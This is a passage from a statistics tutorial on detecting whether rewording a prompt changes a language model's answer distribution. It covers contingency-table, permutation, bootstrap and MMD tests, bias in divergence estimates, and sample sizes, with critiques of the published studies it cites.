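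To test several phrasings at once, the analyst adds a row for each. The null hypothesis is then that all the phrasings have the same answer distribution. Suppose a third phrasing, C, is added to the yes/no example and gets 35 "yes" answers out of 50. The pooled rate is still 70%, so C matches its expected counts exactly and Pearson's statistic stays at 4.76. But the test now has two degrees of freedom, so the p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.092.

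The larger p-value is consistent with the first test. Three phrasings make three pairs, and at least one pair will often look different by chance. The joint test accounts for this, but a test of only the most different pair, chosen after seeing the counts, does not. A significant joint result doesn't show which phrasings differ. Finding out requires comparing the pairs, with a correction for multiple tests.

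### When most answers are rare

The chi-square curve is a good approximation only if the expected counts are large enough. For two-by-two tables, the usual rule is that every expected count should be at least 5. For larger tables, R Documentation's *fisher.test* gives a looser rule, named after the statistician William Cochran, that more than 80% of the cells should have expected counts of at least 5 and none should be below 1. The rule concerns expected counts, so an observed count of zero isn't a problem in itself. When two phrasings have equal numbers of samples, an answer's expected count for each phrasing is half its total, so the answer must occur at least ten times in total to reach 5. The yes/no example meets the rule, with a smallest expected count of 15.

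Open-ended questions often fail the rule, because the model gives a few common answers and many that appear only once. In the extreme case, 50 answers to each of two phrasings fall into 100 different categories. Each category then has one answer and an expected count of 0.5 in each row, so it adds 1 to Pearson's statistic and 2 ln 2 = 1.39 to G, whichever phrasing produced the answer. With 99 degrees of freedom, Pearson's statistic of 100 gives a p-value of 0.45, while G of 138.6 gives 0.005. The G-test result is highly significant, but these data can't show a shift, because any other division of the 100 answers into two batches of 50 would give the same result.

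The Fisher–Freeman–Halton test gives the right answer here, a p-value of 1. It extends Fisher's test to larger tables. It considers every table with the same row and column totals as the observed one, and adds up the probabilities of those that are no more likely than the observed table. In an example from the software vendor SigmaXL, a table of mouth lesions by region, 25 of the 27 cells had expected counts below 5. The chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.14 and the exact test gave 0.01, so an analyst relying on chi-square would have missed an association. The number of possible tables grows quickly with the number of answers and samples. When going through them all takes too long, software can estimate the p-value by simulation.

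Minitab's *Are the results of my chi-square test invalid?* suggests another option, combining categories that have low expected counts with adjacent ones. This makes sense for ordered answers, such as ratings from 1 to 10, but "taxi" and "bus" have no natural order. Merging them into "not by train" would give 30 against 20 under both wordings, and Pearson's statistic would drop from 10 to 0.

Merging answers can also create an apparent shift. Suppose a model gives six answers 11, 6, 10, 6, 10 and 7 times under one wording and 7, 10, 7, 10, 7 and 9 times under another. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.52. If the analyst notices that the first, third and fifth answers were more frequent under the first wording and merges those three, their combined counts are 31 and 21, and the p-value falls to 0.045.

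Merging answer categories is legitimate if the analyst decides on it without knowing how the answers divide between the phrasings. The analyst can define the groups by meaning before collecting any data, or look only at each answer's total across both phrasings and put answers with totals below ten into "other". Refusals should keep their own column if possible.

### McNemar's test needs paired answers

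McNemar's test also uses a two-by-two table, and analysts sometimes apply it to the wrong data. It is for data in which each of many questions (or other items) gets one answer under each of two conditions, and it tests whether the changed answers split evenly between the two directions.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the exact McNemar test with two methods tried on the same 20 problems. Both methods are right on 7 problems and wrong on 4. Only the new method is right on 8, and only the old one is right on 1. If neither method were better, each of the nine disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039.

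Pairing helps because easy and hard items affect both conditions alike. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They calculate that, with typical figures of 50% accuracy and 10% of items changing, treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. The same holds when two prompt templates are applied to one benchmark.

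Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this test too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, although 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right.

The exact version, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's rate averaged 2.0%. The mid-p version's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, and they recommend this version. For the 8-to-1 split, the mid-p version gives p = 0.021.

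Fifty samples of phrasing A and fifty of phrasing B have no such pairing, because the seventh answer to A is no more related to the seventh answer to B than to any other. If the analyst pairs them anyway, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose A gets 30 "yes" answers and B gets 40. Ten more pairs will always change from "no" to "yes" than the reverse, but the total number of changes can range from 10 to 30. McNemar's statistic, the squared difference divided by that total, therefore ranges from 10 down to 3.3, and the p-value from 0.002 to 0.068, for the same 100 answers. Sending the calls in pairs to guard against model updates doesn't change this, because two calls made a second apart are still separate draws.

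### Choosing a test

| Data | Test |
|---|---|
| Two phrasings, two answers, up to about 200 samples each | Boschloo's, or Fisher's with the mid-p-value if the software lacks it |
| Two phrasings, two answers, more samples | Pearson's without Yates's correction if all expected counts are at least 5; otherwise Boschloo's |
| Three or more answers or phrasings, Cochran's conditions met | Pearson's, with $(R-1)(K-1)$ degrees of freedom |
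| Three or more answers or phrasings, many rare answers | Fisher–Freeman–Halton, by simulation if the table is too large |
| Many questions, one yes/no or right/wrong result for each under both phrasings | McNemar's, mid-p version |

The limit of 200 is for convenience. Boschloo's test remains valid above it, but it takes longer to compute and its results get closer to those of Pearson's test as the samples grow. The yes/no example has 50 samples per phrasing, so the rule selects Boschloo's test, which gives a p-value of 0.035.

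## Permutation and bootstrap tests

Fisher's and Boschloo's tests need a table of counts. A permutation test needs only a statistic, which can be any number that the analyst computes from two batches of answers and that tends to grow as the batches become more different. The gap between the "yes" rates would do, and so would the gap between the average lengths. To compare two phrasings, the analyst

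1. computes the statistic for the real batches;
2. pools all the answers, shuffles the phrasing labels among them, and computes the statistic again;
3. repeats the shuffle $B$ times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one;
4. takes $p = (1+\text{count})/(1+B)$.

In the yes/no example, the answers can be represented by 70 cards that say "yes" and 30 that say "no". The analyst shuffles them and deals two piles of 50. The real batches differed by ten "yes" answers, and about 486 of 9,999 shuffles will produce a gap of ten or more in either direction. The p-value is then 487/10,000, or 0.049. Fisher's test gives the same result because it calculates the probabilities of these shuffles directly. The count must include shuffles with a gap of exactly ten. If rounding errors made the software skip them, the p-value would drop to 0.016.

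The p-value varies a little from run to run. With 9,999 shuffles it will usually fall between 0.044 and 0.053, so two analysts with the same 100 answers could disagree about significance. Increasing the number of shuffles to 99,999 narrows the range to about 0.047 to 0.050 and requires no new calls to the model.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is itself one of the possible shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that omitting the 1s usually produces too many false positives. Without them, if ties are rare, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, with 100 shuffles and 9.5% with 20. With the 1s included, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), as *Open CDLM* (2026) notes, so an analyst who corrects for many tests needs many shuffles.

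### Shuffling answers, not similarity scores

The permutation test depends on exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, reordering the pooled answers does not change their joint probability. Independent answers from one distribution have this property. Exchangeability fails if the provider updated the model between the two batches. If the data cover several questions, the analyst has to shuffle within each question. A claim about phrasings in general requires shuffling whole phrasings, keeping each phrasing's answers together.

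Many methods for free text use similarity scores between pairs of answers. These scores are not exchangeable, so the analyst has to shuffle the answers and regroup the scores accordingly. Fifty answers to phrasing A form 1,225 pairs with each other and 2,500 pairs with fifty answers to phrasing B. Each answer to A belongs to 99 of these pairs, so one odd answer changes 99 scores together. Shuffling the 3,725 scores as if they were separate observations makes chance differences look much rarer than they are. For example, if yes/no answers have a 70% chance of "yes" under both phrasings, and each pair scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, shuffling the scores would produce a false positive about a third of the time at a nominal 5% level.

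Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, assumed exchangeability "in the similarity space". Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers in the 2025 version of the method, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis, and explain that the scores are correlated.

The method relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists. The analyst draws $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one, then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt and of every pair with one answer from each prompt. In practice, the analyst then bins the scores, because exact decimals rarely coincide. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the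 two sets of scores, which is zero when the sets have the same distribution. The analyst then shuffles the answers between the prompts, recomputes the divergence each time, and calculates the p-value with the formula above.

### A case study with assigned roles

In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected only non-medical roles to change the answers. The table gives the divergences for two of the models, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.05.

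| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* |

No medical role had a significant effect on either model, but medical roles did affect some smaller models. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust.

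I doubt that the evidence supports this.

However, when Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other embedding models in the paper's appendix, all eight roles had a significant effect, including the four medical ones. All eight were also significant when they kept cosine similarity but replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance, which compares the distances between the two batches with the distances inside each. In that comparison, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was significant for only two roles. Their summary describes the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures, but these two measures disagreed on six of the eight roles. The medical roles probably did change the answers, and the original combination of embedding and divergence failed to detect the change. The paper also doesn't state how many samples per prompt the case study used,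 so readers can't judge how large a shift it could have detected.

### What a similarity score can miss

Rauba and colleagues interpret a non-significant result only as no detectable shift under the chosen similarity score. An embedding might place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" very close together, so a model could switch from one dose to the other without producing a significant result. The researchers interpret a significant result as a shift in meaning, but embeddings can also register tone and length, so a model that gives the same advice with more jokes may produce a tiny p-value.

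The method can also miss a change because it never compares answers to the changed prompt with each other. Suppose a model recommends surgery in half of its answers to the original prompt and in all of its answers to a reworded one, and the similarity is 1 for matching recommendations and 0 otherwise. Two answers to the original prompt match half the time, and an answer to the original matches an answer to the reworded prompt equally often. The test would detect this 50-point shift in only about one experiment in four or five, however many samples the analyst drew. If the analyst treated the reworded prompt as the original and vice versa, the test would easily detect the same shift.

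A follow-up by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, uses the energy distance, which avoids this problem. *Testing for LLM response differences* also applies an energy test to embeddings, with 100 responses per query.

Neither approach shows what changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measure named features of each text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and compare each feature's distribution with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to differences in average, spread and shape. They designed this method to detect a changed model, but an analyst could use it to compare the answers to two phrasings. It can detect only changes in the features it measures.

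### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, also uses pairs from both batches. It starts from a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two answers. If $a$ and $a'$ are independent answers to phrasing A, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent answers to phrasing B, its squared form is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

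The simplest kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. If the "yes" rates are 60% and 80%, answers match 52% of the time within A, 68% within B and 56% across the two, so the statistic is 0.52 + 0.68 − 1.12 = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that with this kernel the statistic equals the sum of the squared differences between answer frequencies, here 0.2² + 0.2². For 30 against 40 "yes" answers, a permutation test on this statistic gives the same p-value as before, 0.049. MMD becomes useful when answers are too long to repeat exactly.

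Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether commercial services were running the models they advertised. Their null hypothesis is about the model, not the wording, but the same calculation can test a rewording. In simulations, they asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per reply. They compared each original model with altered versions, including some with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the word choice) and some that stored the model's numbers at lower precision.

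The best kernel was the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. It had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten samples per prompt from each version. On one set of tests with mixed-language extracts, it detected watermarking 100% of the time, 4-bit storage 93% and 8-bit storage 79%. The exact-match kernel detected each of them at most 5% of the time, because long replies almost never repeat word for word. It could detect any difference with enough samples, but ten per prompt are far too few.

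The median hides large differences between models. The Hamming kernel detected 8-bit storage every time in Llama-3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-positive rate. Each test pooled about 250 replies from each version, and power rose with the number of prompts, so the result does not mean that ten samples are enough for one question.

Gao and colleagues mostly obtained p-values by drawing fresh batches from the original model. A smaller check with 100 shuffles gave similar power. Their procedure doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator when calculating the p-value, which makes false positives slightly more likely.

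The analyst needs to choose a kernel that suits the question. If a rewording makes the model begin with "Well,", every later token shifts position and the Hamming similarity drops sharply, even when the advice is identical. This kernel can also miss a reversal of meaning. Suppose half the replies to A are "take aspirin" and half are "avoid alcohol", while half the replies to B are "take alcohol" and half are "avoid aspirin". Each word is equally common at each position under both phrasings, so the MMD is zero. The analyst must choose the kernel, like the test, before seeing the answers.

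### The bootstrap

A permutation test gives a p-value but no confidence interval. The bootstrap can provide one by using the observed answers to approximate the model's answer distribution. The analyst draws 50 answers with replacement from the 50 answers to A, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, does the same for B, and records the difference in "yes" rates. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If 30 of the 50 answers to A and 40 of the 50 to B are "yes", the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38, almost the same as the 0.025 to 0.375 from the standard-error formula. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a difference in median length.

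Testing requires a different calculation, one that assumes the null hypothesis is true. One way is to draw both batches of 50, with replacement, from the pooled 100 answers. The batches' "yes" counts then differ by ten or more about 4% of the time. Unlike a permutation test, this method lets the total number of "yes" answers vary, and its false-positive rate is only approximately right.

A common mistake is to resample within each phrasing and count how often the resampled difference is at least as large as the observed one. The resampled differences centre on the observed difference, so the p-value is about one half whether the shift is large or small. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025) proves that mistakes of this kind can reduce a test's power to zero as the sample grows. Resampling within each phrasing is valid if the analyst subtracts the observed difference from every resampled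 one before counting.

### Where the bootstrap fails

Small samples make bootstrap intervals too narrow. In simulations on yes/no data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 samples, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals, which calculate the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate, stayed close to 95% throughout. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that only Wilson and Bayesian intervals reached the stated coverage at small sample sizes.

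*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends BCa, a corrected version of the bootstrap, for its better coverage. In the yes/no simulations with 15 samples, however, BCa's coverage was no better, at 68%.

The bootstrap fails worst when rates are near 0 or 1. If all 50 answers to a phrasing are "yes", every resample is also all "yes", and the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true "yes" rate of 98% gives 50 out of 50 "yes" answers 36% of the time. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from about 93% to 100%. If both phrasings give 50 out of 50, the bootstrap estimates a shift of exactly zero with no uncertainty, although the true rates could easily differ by a few points.

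The bootstrap also fails for distances whose true value is zero. Suppose a model chooses among ten answers with equal probability under both phrasings. With 50 samples of each, the observed total variation distance will average about 0.24 by chance alone. Resampling adds the same kind of noise again, so the resampled distances average about 0.34. The 95% interval will therefore almost always lie entirely above zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a shift.

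More samples shrink these distances but do not fix the interval, because the noise in the data and the noise from resampling shrink together. Squared distances such as MMD have a related problem. *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces* (2017) explains that simple resampling is generally inconsistent for such statistics, meaning it can give the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. A permutation test avoids the problem because each shuffle creates two batches of the original size with no real difference between them. In the ten-answer example, the shuffled distances would also average about 0.24, so an observed distance of 0.24 would not be significant.

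## Measuring how large the shift is without counting noise as shift

With enough samples, even a one-point shift gives a tiny p-value, so analysts also report the distance between the two answer distributions. They usually calculate it by treating the observed answer frequencies as the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate is too high on average.

The most common distances besides total variation come from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

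$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It depends on the order of the two distributions and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives an intuitive interpretation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two phrasings and shows us one answer to the chosen phrasing. The divergence is the average amount by which that answer reduces our uncertainty about which phrasing was chosen. It ranges from 0 to one bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

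If wording A gets 30 "yes" answers out of 50 and wording B gets 40, the total variation distance is 0.20. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.105 from A to B and 0.092 from B to A. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.024, despite the 20-point difference, because it grows roughly with the square of the shift.

### Why identical phrasings appear to differ

Suppose a model says "yes" half the time under both phrasings, so the true total variation distance is zero. If we draw ten samples of each, the two "yes" counts will be equal only 18% of the time. Otherwise, the observed distance will be above zero. Because a distance can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out, and the observed distance averages 0.18.

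For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the size of this bias follows from the G statistic. With $n$ samples per phrasing, $G=4n\times\mathrm{JSD}$. If the phrasings have the same distribution over $K$ answers and the expected counts are large, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean is its $K-1$ degrees of freedom. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}]\approx\frac{K-1}{4n}.$$

*Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias for batches of different sizes. When the distributions are the same, the leading term is $\frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)$, so the smaller batch contributes most of it. With four possible answers and ten samples per phrasing, this term is 0.075 nats, three times the value for 30 against 40. The true average is even higher when counts are this small, at 0.092 nats for four equally likely answers.

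Total variation needs a different calculation. An observed frequency is right on average and has variance $p(1-p)/n$, as *Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator* notes. The difference between two such frequencies has twice that variance. If it follows a bell curve around zero, its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the answers and halving the sum gives

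$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]\approx\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi n}}.$$

For a question where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, with ten samples per phrasing, the formula gives 0.18, close to the exact average. In the running example, the pooled "yes" rate of 70% gives the noise levels below.

| Distance | Observed for 30 against 40 | Average if both rates were 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.07 |
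| Jensen–Shannon | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Kullback–Leibler, A to B | 0.105 | 0.02 |

More samples reduce the noise in some distance measures faster than in others. Quadrupling the number of samples cuts the noise to a quarter for Jensen–Shannon divergence, but only to half for total variation distance.

The bias remains when the phrasings really differ. All three distances are convex, so the observed distance is on average at least as large as the true one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mutual information between phrasing and answer, where mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) describes the plug-in estimate of mutual information as biased upward, but Paninski (2003) shows in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that it can be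 biased downward when both variables are random. Here the analyst fixes the number of samples for each phrasing, so the bias can only be upward.

### Answers that appear under only one phrasing

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a worse problem, which is that a single answer can make its estimate infinite. Suppose A gets 30 "yes", 19 "no" and one refusal, and B gets 30 "yes", 20 "no" and no refusals. The formula divides A's refusal rate of 0.02 by B's rate of zero, so the estimated divergence from A to B is infinite, although the estimate from B to A is finite.

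Software often avoids the infinity by replacing the zero with a small constant, but the result then depends on the constant. The divergence is 0.18 with a constant of one in a million and 0.45 with one in a trillion. Either way, a single refusal produces a larger divergence than the 20-point difference between 30 and 40 "yes" answers. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) instead replaces a zero frequency with $1/n$, the smallest nonzero frequency possible in a batch of $n$. Here $1/n$ is 0.02, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 once B's frequencies are rescaled to add up to 1.

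No choice of constant solves this in general. Han and colleagues prove that every estimator of the Kullback–Leibler divergence has unlimited worst-case error at any sample size, even with only two possible answers. An answer can be too rare under B to appear in the samples, yet its exact probability can still change the true divergence by any amount. Estimation becomes possible only if the analyst can assume a limit on how many times more likely any answer is under A than under B.

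The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, because any answer that appears in one batch also appears in the average. For the single refusal it is 0.007, below the 0.01 that noise alone would produce with three answers. It is safer for sampled answers. Yang and colleagues report both divergences but calculate them from the model's answer probabilities, so zero counts don't arise.

### Subtracting the noise

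The simplest correction is to average the distance over the permutation test's shuffles, which estimates the noise level, and subtract that average from the observed distance. This works for any statistic, including those with no convenient formula for the noise. For example, $(K-1)/(4n)$ doesn't apply to the correlated similarity scores that Rauba and colleagues compare. They use the observed divergence as the effect size, so a reader needs the average over the shuffles to tell how much of it is noise.

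Subtraction assumes that noise adds as much to the distance when there is a shift as when there is none. This is roughly true for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the true "yes" rates are 60% and 80%, its true value is 0.024 and the observed value with 50 samples per phrasing averages 0.029, so subtracting 0.005 works well. (Applied to 30 against 40, this gives an estimate of 0.019.)

The assumption fails for total variation. With the same true rates, the observed distance averages 0.201, so noise adds almost nothing. This is because B's observed rate is nearly always above A's, so errors that enlarge the gap cancel errors that shrink it. Subtracting 0.07 would give 0.13 on average and understate the shift by a third. For a yes/no question, the signed difference (B's "yes" rate minus A's) needs no correction, because the bias appears only when the analyst drops the sign.

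A corrected distance will sometimes be negative. An analyst averaging many of them has to keep the negative values, because setting them to zero leaves nearly half the bias in the average Jensen–Shannon divergence for yes/no questions with no shift.

A **bootstrap correction** resamples the answers within each phrasing and subtracts the resulting rise in average distance from the original distance. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* suggests this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where it works if the counts are large, but it does poorly for total variation. In the earlier example with ten equally likely answers and no shift, resampling raises the average distance from 0.24 to 0.34, so the correction subtracts 0.10 and leaves 0.14 instead of 0.

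**Entropy corrections.** The entropy of a distribution, $H(P)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, measures how varied the answers are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals $H(M)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q)$, so an analyst can correct the three entropies separately. As *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains, the entropy of observed frequencies is too low, by about $(K-1)/(2n)$ when $n$ is large. The Miller–Madow correction, from 1955, adds this amount back and uses the number of different answers observed as $K$. The jackknife instead recalculates the entropy with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates from the change:

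$$\hat H_{\mathrm{JK}}=n\hat H-\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat H_{-j},$$

where $\hat H_{-j}$ is the entropy without the $j$-th sample. If every answer appears in both batches, Miller–Madow just subtracts $(K-1)/(4n)$ from the divergence.

Such corrections treat the bias as a series in powers of $1/n$. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) points out that this is reasonable only when the samples include most of the possible answers. If all 100 answers (50 per phrasing) are different, the plug-in divergence is at its maximum of 0.693, even though such data can't show a shift. Miller–Madow and the jackknife both raise the estimate to 0.698, which is impossible because it exceeds that maximum.

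**Unbiased squared distance.** The sum of squared differences between the answer probabilities has an exact correction for any sample size:

$$\sum_k(\hat p_k-\hat q_k)^2-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_k\big[\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)+\hat q_k(1-\hat q_k)\big].$$

For 30 "yes" answers out of 50 against 40 out of 50, the corrected squared distance is 0.080 − 0.016 = 0.064. This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy with an exact-match kernel, calculated without comparing any answer with itself, because those comparisons always match and cause the whole bias. The correction assumes only that the samples are independent. But taking the square root to get an ordinary distance reintroduces bias, and squaring makes shifts among rare answers look negligible. If a rewording replaces 20 answers that each had a 1% chance with 20 new ones, the total variation distance is 0.20, the same as between 60% and 80% "yes",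 but the squared distance is 0.004 instead of 0.08.

**Split-half baseline.** The analyst can also measure the noise directly by drawing 100 samples of phrasing A, splitting them at random into two batches of 50, and measuring the distance between them. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable. Each half must be as large as the batches in the real comparison. Splitting the existing 50 answers to A into two batches of 25 would give a total variation baseline of about 0.11 instead of 0.08. If B's answers might be more varied than A's, a baseline from A alone could be too low, so the analyst should split samples of both phrasings and average the two baselines. Subtracting the baseline from a total variation distance still overcorrects, for the same reason as with shuffles.

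### When there are many possible answers

*Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) gives an example of how bad the plug-in estimate can be. Two batches of 1,000 are drawn from the same 10,000 equally likely answers. Each batch can contain at most a tenth of the possible answers, and the two batches will share only about 90. The observed total variation distance will be about 0.91, although the true distance is zero.

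The overlap between the batches still carries information, since two distributions with no answers in common would produce batches with no overlap. Valiant and Valiant use it by counting how many answers occur once, twice and so on in each batch. They then search for the simplest set of probabilities that would be expected to produce those counts, including probabilities for unseen answers. They prove that this estimates total variation to within $\varepsilon$ from a number of samples proportional to $k/(\varepsilon^2\log k)$, where $k$ is the number of possible answers. They also cite their proof that no method can do much better in the worst case. With fewer than some constant times $k/\log k$ samples, no estimator can reliably come within 0.49 of the true value, while always guessing 0.5 comes within 0.5.

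*Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) compares the plug-in estimator of the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation, with the best possible estimator. With $n$ samples and $k$ possible answers, the plug-in estimator's worst-case error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so it is small only when there are many more samples than possible answers. The best possible estimator has a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{k/(n\ln n)}$, which the plug-in estimator would need about $n\ln n$ samples to match.

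Paninski proves that no entropy estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value if the number of samples grows no faster than $m^{0.99}$, where $m$ is the number of possible answers. The same limit applies to any divergence estimated through entropy. Estimates from small samples can still look precise because they vary little from one sample to the next, even though they are all far too low. With 100 samples from 10,000 equally likely answers, the plug-in entropy estimate is about 4.6 nats too low. The Miller–Madow correction recovers only half a nat of this, and the jackknife one nat.

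These results describe rates of growth and leave out the constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many samples a particular question needs. They do show that a better estimator gains only a logarithmic factor. No general method will get a usable distance from 50 free-text answers per phrasing when nearly all the answers are different.

Merging answers into a few groups, by a rule fixed in advance, is usually more practical. Merging can never increase the true distance between the two wordings' answer distributions, so the true distance after merging is a lower bound on the distance before it. The bound may be loose because merging hides shifts within a group. Paninski describes the same strategy for recordings from nerve cells.

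### Misleading rankings

The bias does most harm when someone ranks models or questions by how sensitive they are to wording. Suppose an analyst samples an expensive model ten times per phrasing and a cheap one 100 times. The expensive model has a 70% chance of answering "yes" under either phrasing, while the cheap model's chance rises from 65% under one to 75% under the other. The observed total variation distance will average about 0.16 for the expensive model and 0.10 for the cheap one, so the expensive model will look more sensitive even though the wording doesn't affect it.

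Equal sample sizes don't fully solve this, because the bias also grows with the variety of answers. With 50 samples per phrasing, a yes/no question with a true 10-point shift gives an average distance of 0.11, while a question with 20 equally likely answers and no shift gives about 0.34. A study could therefore wrongly conclude that open questions are more sensitive to wording than closed ones, when they only have more possible answers. Similarly, a model run at a higher temperature could seem more sensitive than another because its answers would usually be more varied.

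Each question's measured distance is biased upward, so averaging over more questions narrows the error bars around a value that is too high. In the example above, subtracting each question's shuffle average before taking the mean ranks the models correctly. The expensive model's corrected distance averages zero and the cheap model's averages about 0.05, which is still only half its true shift.

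## How many samples are needed to detect a shift between two phrasings

The analyst should choose the number of samples before querying the model, because no later correction can make up for a sample too small to detect the shift. The usual target is 80% power with a false-positive rate of 5%.

Take a yes/no question with true "yes" rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ samples of each phrasing. The standard error of the observed difference is $\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]/n}$, and the test reports a shift when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repetitions, the observed differences form a bell curve around the true shift, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. Power reaches 80% when that point sits on the 1.96 threshold, which means that the true shift equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

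$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5% and becomes 2.58 for a rate of 1%. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power and becomes 1.28 for 90%. The top of the fraction is the variance of single answers, which is largest when the rates are near 50%. The bottom is the squared shift, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Miller derives the same formula for comparing two models on many questions, with an extra term for how much the difference between the models varies across questions. That term is zero when there is only one question.

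| "Yes" rates | Shift in points | Samples per phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 20 | 79 |
| 65% and 75% | 10 | 326 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 | about 1,560 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 432 |
| 87.0% and 94.8% | 7.8 | 210 |

The last row uses the rates that *Testing for LLM response differences* measured for two wordings of its question about RA Fisher. If the rates are unknown, 4 divided by the squared shift is always enough samples per phrasing by this formula, because the two variances add up to at most 0.5. That gives 100 samples per phrasing for a 20-point shift, 400 for 10 points and 40,000 for one point.

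The formula is an approximation, and the required sample size also depends on the test. Fisher's test is more conservative, so it needs about 90 samples per phrasing, rather than 79, to detect a difference between 60% and 80%.

### What 50 or ten samples can detect

With 50 samples of each phrasing and true rates of 60% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is 0.089, and the observed difference must exceed 0.175 to be significant. The power is the share of the bell curve around 0.20 that lies above that threshold, about 61%. To reach 80% power with 50 samples each, the shift would have to be about 25 points, for example from 58% to 83%.

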